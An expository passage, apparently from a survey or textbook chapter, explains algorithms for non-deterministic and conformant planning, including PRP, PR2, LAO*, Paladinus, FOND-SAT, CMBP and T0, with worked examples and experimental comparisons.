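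Returning to the exact intended state can be impossible. In the triangle-tireworld domain, a car drives across a triangular network of places, and any drive may give it a flat tyre. It can change the tyre only where there is a spare. Suppose the planner expected the car to arrive with good tyres at a place that has a spare. If the car gets a flat on the way, it can use the spare, but the spare is then gone, so the car can't return to the intended state.

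### PRP: keeping only what matters

The planner PRP, which Muise, McIlraith and Beck introduced in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012), solves this problem by aiming for a partial state. This state includes only what the rest of the old plan requires, which here is a car with good tyres in the right place. PRP limits the effort it spends on such local repairs because they tend to help only when very short.

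PRP stores its whole policy as instructions that each pair a partial state with an action. It regresses the goal through each classical plan, one action at a time, to find what must hold before each step. A single instruction, such as "if the agent is at the door and the door is open, cross", can then cover many complete states. If several instructions match a state, PRP uses the one that was closest to the goal in its classical plan. Adding an instruction can therefore change what the agent does in states that PRP has already checked, so PRP repeats the check until the policy no longer changes.

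To measure the benefit, Muise and colleagues added between one and five irrelevant yes-or-no variables to a set of block-stacking tasks and let every action flip them at random. PRP solved 130 of the 150 tasks, while a version that used complete states solved 85. The 20 tasks that PRP did not solve were too large for the program to read.

They also ran both versions with no advance planning, so each made a new plan only when it met an unfamiliar state. With two irrelevant variables, the version with partial states took 74 actions on average to reach the goal, and the version with complete states took about 17,600. Both reached the goal every time, but poor replanning sometimes left the agent in a loop that it had little chance of leaving on each round.

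PRP treats dead ends in a similar way. Suppose the robot has fallen on the stairs while the corridor lights were on:

1. PRP removes details from the description of the dead end, as long as what remains is still enough to rule out success. It tests this in a simplified task where facts, once true, stay true. If the goal is out of reach even there, it is out of reach in the real task. For the robot, only "position = X" remains.
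2. It regresses this condition through every outcome that could bring it about. The fall on the stairs gives "position = L: stairs".
3. It records the result as a forbidden state-action pair, which rules out the stairs in L whatever the state of the lights.
4. It discards the policy and starts again, keeping the forbidden pairs.

In triangle-tireworld, a typical dead end is a flat tyre at a place without a spare. PRP drops the information about spares elsewhere, so a single forbidden pair rules out driving there in a huge number of states. NDP and FIP would have to find the same mistake repeatedly.

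If PRP runs out of time or no strong-cyclic plan exists, it returns the policy it has found that reaches the goal most often in simulation. Classical planning usually takes up more than 99 per cent of its running time.

### PR2: two linked graphs

In *PRP Rebooted*, Muise and colleagues present PR2, a new planner with the same basic loop. PR2 maintains two graphs. One is the controller, a compact form of the policy. Each of its nodes contains a partial state and an action, and has an arrow for each outcome that PR2 has dealt with. The other graph contains the complete states that PR2 has explored. Each of these states belongs to one controller node, and many states can share the same node.

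When PR2 takes up an explored state, it first checks whether the controller can already handle it, either through an arrow for the outcome that led there or through a node whose condition the state satisfies. PR2 calls the classical planner only if it finds neither.

A new connection can add requirements to earlier steps. Suppose a car drives from A to B and then on to the goal, and it may get a flat on the way to B. The first classical plan ignores flats, so the condition for driving to B is "car at A, tyres good". PR2 then finds that the car can change a flat tyre at B if there is a spare. Driving to B is safe only if B has a spare, so PR2 adds this to the condition for the drive. Earlier actions may then need stronger conditions too, so PR2 continues backward until nothing changes, a process called fixed-point regression. PR2 puts the stronger condition in a copy of the node, because other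 states may rely on the original.

PR2 also marks the controller nodes from which success is already guaranteed under fairness:

1. Set aside every node with an outcome that has no arrow yet.
2. Set aside every node from which an arrow leads to a node already set aside, and repeat.
3. Mark the rest.

A marked node can't lead to an unhandled outcome, and PR2 adds a node only as part of a path to the goal, so any state that satisfies a marked node's condition needs no further exploration. This saves a lot of exploration in triangle-tireworld, where the car may or may not use the spare at each place it passes and the number of reachable states therefore grows exponentially with the route's length.

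The classical planner still tends to choose plans that depend on luck. PR2 counters this by changing the heuristic, the estimate of the remaining distance to the goal that guides the search. The usual estimate comes from a plan for the simplified task in which facts, once true, stay true. PR2 adds a penalty for each action in that plan that a forbidden pair might rule out. It keeps these actions in the estimate because they may be allowed by the time the agent needs them, and removing them could make a good state look like a dead end.

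Muise and colleagues tested PR2 on 800 tasks from 18 domains, then switched off its features one at a time. They calculated the score by adding up the share of tasks solved in each domain, so the maximum is 18. The complete planner scored 17.75.

| Feature switched off | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| penalty for possibly forbidden actions | 2.84 |
| checking a new plan's unlucky outcomes for dead ends before using it | 1.57 |
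| full marking of guaranteed nodes | 0.76 |
| abandoning everything that depends on a choice leading to a dead end | 0.74 |
| trying the task with some objects removed | 0.74 |

The last feature works because removing objects only takes actions away, so a plan for the smaller task also solves the original.

No version with a feature missing solved a task that the complete planner couldn't. But the last three losses all come from one domain, tireworld-truck, where removing any one feature cut the share of solved tasks from nearly all to between 20 and 30 per cent. Outside that domain, those features didn't increase the number of tasks solved. Switching off the heuristic, by contrast, also hurt performance in triangle-tireworld and two other domains.

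### Why the plan may contain a loop

Like the shrinking method for strong-cyclic plans, repeated classical planning can return the pushing policy in the porter variant. A classical planner does not favor "porter" over "push-open", since both lead from D to O in one step. Muise and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of PRP.

*Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) notes that a strong plan is a strong-cyclic plan with no cycles. However, the planner can't always find a strong plan by forbidding any action that closes a cycle, the way it forbids actions that lead to dead ends. This would work for "push" in D, because an action that can leave the agent in the same state is never part of a memoryless strong plan.

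Longer cycles are harder to handle because the planner would have to try different combinations of actions, whereas an action that may lead to a dead end is wrong in every combination. Suppose action a leads from s to t, and action b leads from t either to the goal or back to s. A strong plan can't use both, but it might use a with a safer action in t, or b with a safer action in s.

A modeller can still get a strong plan from these planners by adding the action counter described earlier, but the planner may have to handle the same situation separately for each value of the counter.

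### Misleading plans and late dead ends

The loop accounts for uncertainty only after the classical planner has chosen a plan, so the planner tends to find a short plan that depends on luck before a longer one that works. In triangle-tireworld, for example, it first returns the direct route to the goal, which has no spare tires, rather than the longer route, which has a spare at every stop.

Geffner and Geffner make this precise. Let m be the length of the shortest successful execution of any strong-cyclic plan. A weak plan with fewer than m actions is misleading, because it can't be a successful execution of any strong-cyclic plan. For the robot, m is 3, so the one-step plan "stairs-arrive" is misleading. The planner makes two extra calls because of it.

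Dead ends are not a problem in themselves if a task has few misleading plans. Alford and colleagues built a domain called Lost in Space to test this. An agent has to get from one end of a line of n places to the other. It can walk one place at a time or teleport anywhere, but teleporting may leave it lost for good. In the determinized task, teleporting always looks best, so NDP2 has to rule it out repeatedly. Alford and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of n³ calls, but NDP2 still solved every task, with up to 100 places.

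The number of misleading plans can also grow exponentially. Geffner and Geffner describe a car that can reach its goal by a short road or a much longer one. Spares are available everywhere except at the last three places on the short road. The car can carry one spare and can load and unload spares on the way. A classical planner can add any number of pointless moves of spares to the short route, and each combination is a different plan. With one optional move at each of 20 places, there are already more than a million plans.

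Forbidden pairs can eliminate many of these plans at once, but only if the planner detects that the arrangement of spares farther back doesn't matter. Geffner and Geffner judge that PRP does this only to a limited extent, and in their tests it did much worse on this domain than the BDD planner Gamer.

The short road also shows why planners find some dead ends late. A car carrying a spare survives its first flat near the end of the road, but a second flat strands it. PR2 checks a new plan for outcomes one unlucky step away from it, so it can miss this dead end at first. By the time a planner finds the dead end, it may have worked out what to do after every possible flat along the road. PRP then discards that policy and starts again.

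## Searching forward for small policies: AND/OR graphs and SAT

A classical planner builds a whole plan before anything checks the bad outcomes of its actions. Other forward planners consider all of an action's outcomes when they choose it, so they can reject the stairs because of the possible fall without first building a plan that depends on arriving safely.

### AND/OR graphs

These planners search an AND/OR graph. An OR node is a state, where the planner must choose one action. An AND node is an action taken in a state, and the planner must handle every outcome of that action. For the robot, L is an OR node with branches to the AND nodes "stairs" and "walk", and "stairs" has branches to B and X.

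Bonet and Hansen, in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, define a solution graph as a part of the AND/OR graph that contains the start, exactly one branch of each OR node in it, and all branches of each AND node in it. A solution graph therefore represents a policy and every possible outcome of its actions. It is complete when every path from the start ends at a goal. Until then, some paths end at open states, whose actions the planner hasn't yet examined.

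### AO\* and the trouble with loops

The algorithm AO\* finds solution graphs that have no cycles. As Bercher and Mattmüller (2009) note in *Solving Non-deterministic Planning Problems with Pattern Database Heuristics*, it can therefore find strong plans. It uses a heuristic h to estimate the remaining cost from each open state, and it alternates two steps:

1. Forward: follow the best-looking actions from the start and expand one or more of the open states they lead to.
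2. Backward: revise the cost estimates of the earlier states, and choose their best actions again.

Bonet and Hansen describe AO\* with expected costs. A FOND task has no probabilities, so a planner can use the worst case instead. If each action costs 1, the estimate for a state that is not a goal is

V(s) = min over a ∈ A(s) of [1 + max over s′ ∈ γ(s, a) of V(s′)].

Let h be the length of the shortest plan in the determinized task, so that h(D) = 2, h(O) = 1 and h(X) = ∞. Suppose the porter is at the door and the robot can't push:

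| State expanded | Estimates for its actions | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| L | stairs: 1 + max(0, ∞) = ∞; walk: 1 + 2 = 3 | walk |
| D | porter: 1 + 1 = 2 | porter |
| O | cross: 1 + 0 = 1 | cross |

The graph is now complete, and the robot needs at most three actions.

If the robot has to push instead, the estimate for D becomes V(D) = 1 + max(V(O), V(D)). AO\*'s backward step updates each state after its successors, but D is its own successor, so no such order exists. Repeating the update raises V(D) from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and so on without limit. An infinite value is correct for strong planning, because the number of pushes has no upper bound, but it is useless for finding a strong-cyclic plan.

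### LAO\* and MyND

The average over outcomes can stay finite even when the maximum doesn't. If the two outcomes of "push" have equal weight, the update is V(D) = 1 + ½V(O) + ½V(D). Starting from V(D) = 2, repeated updates give 2.5, 2.75, 2.875 and so on, approaching 3. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) extended AO\* to solutions with loops. Their algorithm, LAO\*, replaces the single backward pass with value iteration, which repeats the updates until the estimates settle.

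Bonet and Hansen warn that a naive version, which expands one state at a time and waits for the estimates to settle each time, can be extremely slow. Improved LAO\* expands all the open states of the current solution graph together and updates each state in that graph only once per round.

The planner MyND, which Mattmüller, Ortlieb and colleagues (2010) presented in *Pattern Database Heuristics for Fully Observable Nondeterministic Planning*, uses LAO\* to look for strong-cyclic plans. Winterer, Wehrle and Katz, in *Structural Symmetries for Fully Observable Nondeterministic Planning*, set out the steps of this version, on which they build their own planner:

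1. Follow the best actions from the start and collect the open states they lead to. If there are none, collect open states from anywhere in the graph.
2. Expand all of these states, and give each new state a heuristic estimate.
3. Run value iteration on the expanded states and on every state from which the graph leads to them.
4. Label the states that are solved, and stop once the start is among them.

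The second half of step 1 matters when the best actions form a loop with no way out. The policy then isn't a solution, but it leads to no open states, so the planner has to look for them elsewhere.

The labels in step 4 have to allow for loops. AO\* labels a state solved once every outcome of its best action is solved. Under this rule, D could never be labelled solved through "push", because it would already need that label. For a strong-cyclic plan, a planner can label a whole group of states together. Each state in the group needs an action whose outcomes all stay among solved states or reach the goal, and each also needs a path to the goal. MyND can then reuse solved states. *Simple and Fast Strong Cyclic Planning for Fully-Observable Nondeterministic Planning Problems* (Fu, 2011), which introduced the rival planner FIP, objects that MyND's labelling adds substantial overhead.

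Most heuristics for these planners come from the determinized task. Bercher and Mattmüller argue that the usual estimates, which assume that facts stay true once they become true, do not properly account for uncertain outcomes. They tried pattern databases instead. A pattern is a small subset of the task's variables. The planner ignores the other variables, solves the smaller task that remains for each of its states, and stores the costs in a table. Mattmüller and colleagues added a local search that chooses the patterns, so nobody has to select them by hand for each new domain.

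A planner can also skip redundant states. If a vehicle has a left and a right place for two parcels, it makes no difference which parcel is on which side, so Winterer and colleagues keep only one of the two arrangements. *Stubborn Sets for Fully Observable Nondeterministic Planning* prunes the search differently, using the fact that some actions don't affect one another.

### Paladinus: a depth limit that grows

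*Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (Pereira, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) presents Paladinus, a planner that avoids value iteration. Paladinus searches depth-first up to a limit, initially the heuristic estimate for the initial state, and starts again with a higher limit if it finds no plan.

For each outcome of an action, Paladinus adds the depth at which that outcome occurs to its heuristic estimate. An optimistic version compares the smallest of these sums with the limit, and a pessimistic version compares the largest. If the sum is over the limit, Paladinus skips the action for now, and the smallest sum it has skipped becomes the next limit. It rejects any action with an infinite estimate for one of its outcomes, which here rules out the stairs immediately. With the heuristic used above and no porter, the search runs as follows:

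| Limit | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | skips "walk" (sum 3) | skips "walk" (sum 3) |
| 3 | finds the pushing policy | skips "push" (sum 4) |
| 4 | | finds the pushing policy |

Paladinus needs two passes over the outcomes of "push". In the first, the failed push leads back to D, which is on the current path and has no known route to the goal, so this outcome doesn't yet count as solved. The successful push leads through O to B, which gives D a route to the goal, so the failed push counts as solved in the second pass. Paladinus adds an action to the policy only when all its outcomes are solved. In a loop without an exit, no outcome reaches the goal, so none counts as solved and Paladinus adds none of the loop's actions.

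Pereira and colleagues also bound the search depth. They define a plan's critical value as the length of its longest execution from the start, where an execution ends at the first repeated state. The pushing policy has a critical value of 3, from the execution L, D, O, B. If the heuristic never overestimates, the optimistic version finds a plan without searching deeper than the smallest critical value of any strong-cyclic plan.

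A heuristic that overestimates can still work better in practice. On 590 test tasks, the optimistic version solved 145 without a heuristic. It solved 255 with hMAX, which counts only the hardest fact the agent still needs to achieve and never overestimates. It solved 335 with hADD, which adds up the difficulty of all those facts and often overestimates. Paladinus can also store unpromising states and avoid them until the limit rises, which increased the number solved with hADD to 411.

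### Searching among whole policies

Messa and Pereira introduced the AND\* algorithm in 2023, then described and improved it in *Policy-Space Search* (2024). AND\* treats each partly built policy as a node in its search. It starts with the empty policy and repeatedly takes the most promising policy it has. If that policy isn't a solution, AND\* picks a state that the policy can lead to but doesn't cover, and makes one extended copy of the policy for each action available there. For the robot, the empty policy produces "in L, stairs" and "in L, walk". AND\* extends the second with "in D, push" and then "in O, cross".

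AND\* ranks each candidate by a lower limit on how many states any solution that extends it must cover. The simplest limit is the number of states already covered plus the number that still need an instruction, and distance estimates from a classical heuristic can raise it. With such a ranking, the first solution AND\* finds covers as few states as possible.

Many candidate policies differ in ways that don't matter. Messa and Pereira give a fast procedure that constructs a solution from only the set of states it should cover. If some solution covers exactly that set, a planner can keep only actions whose outcomes all stay in the set or reach the goal, then build outward from the goal as in the last part of the shrinking method. The search therefore doesn't need to try every assignment of actions to the same states. When AND\* used this and related ideas to discard equivalent candidates, it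 generated on average about a hundredth as many policies.

### FOND-SAT: fixing the size first

A policy that covers few complete states may not have the shortest description, because one instruction can apply to many states. Geffner and Geffner's planner FOND-SAT therefore looks directly for a small controller, a graph in which each node prescribes one action and has an arrow for each outcome of that action. It fixes the number of nodes, k, and writes a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when a suitable controller with k nodes exists. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

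The count k includes a start node and a goal node. With b for a single outcome of an action, the main variables are:

| Variable | Meaning if true |
|---|---|
| p(n) | fact p must hold whenever the agent is at node n |
| (n, b) | the agent takes the action with outcome b at node n |
| (n, b, n′) | after outcome b at node n, the agent moves to node n′ |
| ReachI(n) | a path leads from the start node to n |
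| ReachG(n, j) | the goal node is within j steps of n |

The formula combines the following constraints:

- The start node can require only facts that are true in the initial state. The goal node requires all the goal facts.
- Each node with an action has just one, includes all of that action's outcomes, and requires its preconditions.
- Every outcome leads to a next node. That node can require a fact only if the outcome makes it true, or if the previous node required it and the outcome doesn't delete it.
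- The goal node must be within k steps of every node that the start node can lead to.

Unlike Baral and colleagues' earlier encoding, the formula has no variables for individual states, so it stays manageable even when the task has billions of states.

FOND-SAT begins with k = 2 and adds a node each time the formula turns out to be unsatisfiable. Without the porter, the robot needs three different actions, and each node can hold only one. The first success therefore comes at k = 4, with three action nodes and the goal node:

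| Node | Facts required | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | in L, door shut | walk | 2 |
| 2 | at door, door shut | push | 3 if the door opens, 2 if it stays shut |
| 3 | at door, door open | cross | goal |
| goal | in B | none | |

To execute a controller, the agent must track its current node as well as observe the outcomes, and the current node acts as a small memory. Two nodes can require the same facts but prescribe different actions, so a controller can express a plan such as "push twice, then ask the porter".

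### Changing the guarantee with one rule

The constraint on ReachG determines which kind of plan the solver finds. For a strong-cyclic plan, a node is within j + 1 steps of the goal if at least one of its next nodes is within j steps. For a strong plan, all of its next nodes must be within j steps. Node 2 above satisfies the first rule because of node 3, but it can't satisfy the second because it is one of its own next nodes and would have to be closer to the goal than itself. If the porter is there, the solver can give node 2 the action "porter", with a single arrow to node 3, which satisfies both rules.

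Geffner and Geffner also handle tasks that mix fair and unfair actions. The formula then uses the strong-cyclic rule at nodes with a fair action and the strong rule at the others. In the earlier task with two actions, *a* leads from the start to one of two places, and *b* leads from either place to the goal or back to the start. If only *a* is fair, the formula has no solution, because the strong rule requires the start to be closer to the goal than both places, while the strong-cyclic rule requires at least one of the places to be closer than the start.

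Reasoning about all outcomes at once helps FOND-SAT on tasks with many misleading plans. But the number of variables grows with the square of the number of controller nodes, and Geffner and Geffner found that the planner had difficulty with controllers of more than about 30 nodes.

### Why the size of a policy matters

Geffner and Geffner give an example where listing a policy state by state is infeasible. A car drives along a single road through places 0 to m and may get a flat tyre on each stretch. Every place has a spare, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the route, as in triangle-tireworld.

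Let m be 20, and suppose the car changes a flat as soon as it arrives. A policy that lists every state the car might be in before the goal then has about 1.6 million entries. Because the spares behind the car no longer matter, a controller needs only two nodes for each place between the start and the goal, one for driving on and one for changing a flat. With a start node and a goal node, that makes 40. An engineer can read and check 40 nodes, and they take up almost no memory in the car.

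Paladinus and MyND list complete states, so their policies can be long even when the underlying rule is simple. In one test domain, a robot crosses a row of rooms whose doors open and close at random. Pereira and colleagues report that both planners' policies averaged 670 entries there, compared with 16 for PRP and FOND-SAT. Muise and colleagues modeled PR2's compact controller partly on FOND-SAT.

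A planner can also shorten a policy after finding it. Messa and Pereira's compressor takes a policy over complete states from any FOND planner and expresses the same instructions with the fewest possible partial states. This lets AND\* search with complete states and still return a compact policy.

Some tasks have no small controller. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a million for 20 discs. Every move has only one outcome, so a controller that returned to an earlier node would repeat the same moves forever, and it therefore needs a separate node for every move. A short computer program can solve the puzzle, but only because it can calculate with the positions of the discs, which this kind of controller can't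 do.

### What a failed search proves

If the formula for k nodes is unsatisfiable, no controller of this kind with k nodes exists. A larger one may still exist, as the robot's task shows at k = 2 and k = 3. Because the formulas for smaller sizes were unsatisfiable, the first controller FOND-SAT finds has as few nodes as possible. If the solver runs out of time or memory, we don't know whether a controller exists, even for that value of k.

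To prove that a task has no strong-cyclic plan, FOND-SAT has to fail at k = |S| + 1, where |S| is the number of states. A strong-cyclic plan never needs more nodes than that, because in the worst case each state needs its own node. For the robot's five states, a failure at k = 6 would prove that no such plan exists. With thirty yes-or-no variables, k would have to exceed a billion, so on an unsolvable task of that size FOND-SAT would in practice keep adding nodes until it ran out of time.

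Paladinus can sometimes stop much earlier. If a search fails and the limit didn't cut anything off, raising the limit can't help, so Paladinus reports that the task is unsolvable. AND\* does the same when it has no candidate policies left to extend.

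## Planning without any observation

The planners described so far assume that the agent sees which state each action leads to. A robot whose camera has failed can't see this, so it needs a conformant plan, a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state and under every outcome. In the porter variant, "walk, porter, cross" is such a plan. Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, trace the problem to Michie's Blind Robot of 1974, a machine without sensors that may start anywhere in a room and still has to reach its goal.

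### Belief states

The agent doesn't know its state, but a planner can work out the set of states it might be in, which is its belief state. At first this is the set of possible initial states. If the agent takes action a in belief state B, the next belief state contains everything that could follow from any member of B:

γ(B, a) = ⋃ γ(s, a), taken over all s ∈ B.

A sequence of actions is a conformant plan if the agent can take each action in order and the last belief state contains only goal states.

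Suppose the robot is in an unknown cell of a dark 5 by 5 grid and has to reach the bottom left corner. It can move one cell left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Moving left four times and then down four times is a conformant plan:

| Moves so far | Where the robot may be | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| none | anywhere | 25 |
| 1 left | columns 1 to 4 | 20 |
| 2 left | columns 1 to 3 | 15 |
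| 3 left | columns 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 4 left | column 1 | 5 |
| 4 left, 1 down | lowest four cells of column 1 | 4 |
| 4 left, 2 down | lowest three | 3 |
| 4 left, 3 down | lowest two | 2 |
| 4 left, 4 down | the corner | 1 |

The belief state shrinks because of the walls. A robot in column 2 moves into column 1, while a robot already in column 1 stays there, so two possibilities become one. After eight moves the position is certain, although the robot has observed nothing. It could then reach the centre of the grid in four more moves.

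If each move may also fail and leave the robot in place, the belief state never shrinks. After a hundred moves to the left, all 25 cells are still possible, because every move might have failed. The fairness assumption doesn't help, because a fixed sequence contains only a fixed number of tries. A robot that could see its position would have a strong-cyclic plan, but no conformant plan exists.

### Acting safely without knowing the state

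An action is applicable in a belief state only if the agent can take it in every state that the belief state contains. Cimatti and Roveri reject plans that break this rule as "reckless". Their example is starting to repair an electrical device without being sure the power is off.

The rule can leave an agent with no available action. Suppose bumping into a wall would break the robot, so the model allows a move only if there is a free cell in that direction. In the belief state with 25 cells, every direction is blocked from some cells, so the robot can't move at all. A robot that could see would reach the corner in at most eight moves.

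The same holds for bad states. If an action is dangerous in even one of the states the agent might be in, the agent can't safely take it. Several safe states can therefore form an unsafe belief state. Suppose a cart that can't stop is rolling towards a fork, and one of the two branches has a hole in it. A driver who can see the hole can take the other branch, but if the driver can't see it, neither turn is safe. A planner for agents without sensors therefore has to compute the unsafe region over belief states, which far outnumber states, with more than 33 million for the 25 cells alone.

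If a problem has a conformant plan, it also has a strong plan, because an agent that can observe the state could follow the same sequence of actions. The reverse is false, since the cart problem has a one-step strong plan with observation but no plan without it. This happens when states that the agent can't tell apart need different actions, and no sequence it can safely carry out first would lead from all of them to the same state.

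Extra actions can sometimes make up for the missing observation. In Cimatti and Roveri's running example, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. Dunking may clog the toilet, and the agent can't dunk again until the toilet is clear. Flushing always clears it. The agent starts without knowing which package contains the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged, and it must finish with the bomb disarmed and the toilet clear.

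| Action | Bomb afterwards | Toilet afterwards | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | armed, in 1 or 2 | clear or clogged | 4 |
| flush | armed, in 1 or 2 | clear | 2 |
| dunk 1 | armed only if in 2 | clear or clogged | 4 |
| flush | armed only if in 2 | clear | 2 |
| dunk 2 | disarmed | clear or clogged | 4 |
| flush | disarmed | clear | 2 |

Each of the first two flushes makes the dunk after it applicable in every possible state. An agent that could observe the full state would need at most three actions. The two states left at the end differ only in which package held the bomb, and the goal doesn't depend on that.

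### Searching through belief states

The early planner CGP (Smith and Weld, *Conformant Graphplan*, 1998) extends Graphplan, a classical planner that builds a layered graph of what could become true after each step and then searches the graph for a plan. CGP builds a separate graph for each possible world. When it chooses an action to help in one world, it also has to deal with any harm the action does in the others. CGP was significantly faster than two earlier conformant planners that worked with probabilities.

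Conformant Graphplan (CGP) slows down sharply as the number of possible worlds grows. Cimatti and Roveri tested it on a robot that has to secure the windows in a ring of five rooms. On the harder of two goals, CGP took 0.02 seconds with one possible starting state, about 2 seconds with four and 6 minutes with eight. With 16, it didn't finish within two hours.

Bonet and Geffner's planner GPT, from *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000), searches for the shortest path from the initial belief state to one that contains only goal states. A heuristic guides the search, but good heuristics for belief states are hard to find. One natural heuristic is the distance to the goal from the farthest cell where the robot might be. When the goal is the corner of the 5 by 5 grid, this gives 8, which is correct. When the goal is the centre, it gives 4, but the shortest plan takes 12 moves because the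 robot has to go to the walls to find out where it is. On a 20 by 20 grid, GPT took 0.6 seconds to find a plan for the corner and 94 seconds for the centre.

Cimatti and Roveri's own planner, CMBP, works backward from the goal and stores belief states as BDDs. It pairs each plan with the largest belief state from which that plan is certain to work:

1. Pair the empty plan with the set of goal states.
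2. Put each action in front of each plan from the previous round. Pair the new plan with all states where the action is applicable and leads only into the old plan's belief state.
3. Discard plans with an empty belief state, or with one that an earlier round has already produced.
4. Stop with a solution when some belief state contains every possible start. Stop with a proof that no conformant plan exists when a round leaves no plans.

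In a corridor of three cells numbered from the left, with the goal in cell 1, the plan "left" works from cells 1 and 2, and "left, left" works from all three. The backward method for strong plans can choose a different action for every state it adds, but an agent without sensors must take the same action in every state it might be in. CMBP therefore tracks separately which states each plan works from. It stores this information for all plans of a given length in a single BDD, so it can extend them all at once. The first plan it finds is as short as possible.

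The number of possible starting states and outcomes affected CMBP much less than it affected the other planners. In a ring of ten rooms with 590,490 possible starting states, CMBP found a plan of 29 actions in under two minutes, while GPT ran out of memory at nine rooms. Cimatti and Roveri also added facts that change unpredictably with every action. In a ring of four rooms, increasing these facts from two to five raised GPT's time from 1 second to 68, but CMBP's time hardly changed. CGP was faster than both on a version of the bomb task without clogging, because its plans can dunk all the packages in one parallel step. CMBP's BDDs, like any others, can grow exponentially on some tasks.

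CMBP was also good at showing that no plan exists. In the omelette task, an agent has to collect a number of good eggs in a bowl, and any egg may be bad. A way to test the bowl would let the agent throw out bad eggs and try again, possibly forever, but without one it has no conformant plan. CMBP proved this for 20 eggs in under half a second. GPT needed almost four minutes for 15 eggs and ran out of memory at 20.

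*Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* (Brafman and Hoffmann, 2004) describes Conformant-FF, a planner that stores the sequence of actions leading to each point in the search instead of a belief state. To find out what is certain at that point, the planner turns the sequence into a logical formula and checks whether the formula has a solution. For example, if no solution leaves the door shut, the door is certainly open. Storing only the actions saves memory, but the planner has to reason about the whole sequence repeatedly.

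### Translating the task into classical planning

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2009) describes T0, a planner that avoids searching belief states explicitly. T0 translates a conformant task into a classical one and passes it to the classical planner FF. The basic translation assumes that each action has only one result in any given state, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state.

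The translated task has facts of the form KL/t, which means "if t was true at the start, L is certainly true now". The assumption t is called a tag. An object's location may be unknown, but the truth of each conditional statement is known, so the new task has a single known initial state.

In an example adapted from Palacios and Geffner, a sample is in lab 1 or lab 2, and a robot that starts with an empty gripper has to bring it to lab 3. The action "pick i" picks up the sample if it is in lab i and the gripper is empty. If the gripper holds the sample, "pick i" puts it down in lab i. The action "drop i" also puts a held sample down in lab i. Each action includes any driving needed, and the robot can attempt any of them at any time.

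The tags are "in 1" and "in 2". The original rule for "drop 3" is "if held, then in 3". For each tag t, the translation replaces it with two rules:

- Support: if K(held)/t is true, make K(in 3)/t true.
- Cancellation: if K(not held)/t is false, make K(not in 3)/t false.

The second rule removes statements that may no longer be true. If the gripper might be holding the sample, then after "drop 3" the planner can no longer treat "the sample is not in lab 3" as certain.

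| Action | Certain if the sample began in lab 1 | Certain if it began in lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | in 1 | in 2 |
| pick 1 | held | in 2 |
| drop 3 | in 3 | in 2 |
| pick 2 | in 3 | held |
| drop 3 | in 3 | in 3 |

The goal is K(in 3), with no tag. The planner reaches it with an artificial action called a merge, which makes K(in 3) true if K(in 3)/(in 1) and K(in 3)/(in 2) are both true. This reasoning by cases is valid because the sample must have started in one of the two labs. Removing the merge from the classical plan leaves the conformant plan "pick 1, drop 3, pick 2, drop 3".

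The first "drop 3" is necessary. Without it, a robot that had picked up the sample in lab 1 would put it down in lab 2 when executing "pick 2". The planner detects this because "pick 2" makes K(held)/(in 1) false.

Palacios and Geffner prove that every plan found this way is conformant if each tag describes a possible start and the tags in each merge cover all the cases. The choice of tags determines whether the translation captures every conformant plan.

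### How many tags a task needs

One tag for each possible start is always enough, but that means 10,000 tags on a 100 by 100 grid. The robot's final column depends only on its starting column, and its final row only on its starting row, so the planner can use 100 tags for columns and 100 for rows and merge the two parts of the goal separately.

Suppose a robot has ten keys, at least one of which opens a door. There are 1,023 possible combinations of working keys, but the planner needs only ten tags, one for each key. A plan that works whenever exactly one key fits, whichever key that is, has to try all ten, so it also works when several fit.

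Palacios and Geffner measure this with a number they call width. For each precondition and each part of the goal, they collect the uncertain statements about the start that can affect it, such as "the robot is in column 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5". They then find the smallest number of these statements that settles everything relevant once one possibility is chosen from each. The width of the task is the largest of these numbers. The grid and the keys both have width 1, because choosing a possibility from one statement is enough.

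The size of a complete translation grows exponentially with the task's width, but for a fixed width it grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Most of the standard test domains that Palacios and Geffner examined have width 1. A task in which a robot must collect m objects from unknown places with a gripper that holds one at a time has width m, because each object's location affects whether the gripper is empty and therefore whether the robot can pick up any of the others.

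T0 first tries the translation that is complete for width 1, which sometimes also works for tasks of greater width. If FF finds no plan, T0 builds a translation that is always complete but may be exponentially large.

In the experiments, T0 spent less time per search node than Conformant-FF in one task and needed fewer nodes in another. In a task about a safe with 100 possible combinations, both planners examined about 100 nodes. Conformant-FF took more than 20 minutes because it was slow to compute which facts were certain at each node, while T0 took 2.5 seconds in total. When a robot had to find the centre of a 12 by 12 grid, Conformant-FF examined 39,000 nodes without finding a plan, while FF, run on T0's translation, found one after 72.

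T0 ran out of memory on a 100 by 100 grid problem that the BDD planner KACMBP solved in 0.3 seconds. T0's plans can also be needlessly long. For a robot that starts in an unknown corner of an 80 by 80 grid and has to reach the centre, T0 returned a plan of 1,798 actions, while MBP returned one of 240.

The translation can handle an action with several outcomes by adding a hidden fact to the initial state that determines which outcome will occur, but the action then has the same outcome every time the agent takes it. Suppose an action moves a robot either up or right. If the robot takes it four times from the bottom left corner of the 5 by 5 grid, it can end up only in the top left or bottom right corner in the translated task. In the original task, it could also end up in any of the cells between them that are four moves from the start. Palacios and Geffner therefore either give each use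 of the action its own hidden fact or make the planner discard everything that depended on the previous outcome before it uses the action again.

### Uses in practice

Palacios and Geffner acknowledge that few practical problems are purely conformant. Cimatti and Roveri mention two candidates: bringing a microprocessor into a known state when it powers up, and testing software whose internal state is hidden. More often, conformant planning is a component of planners that use observations, because parts of their plans have to work without them.

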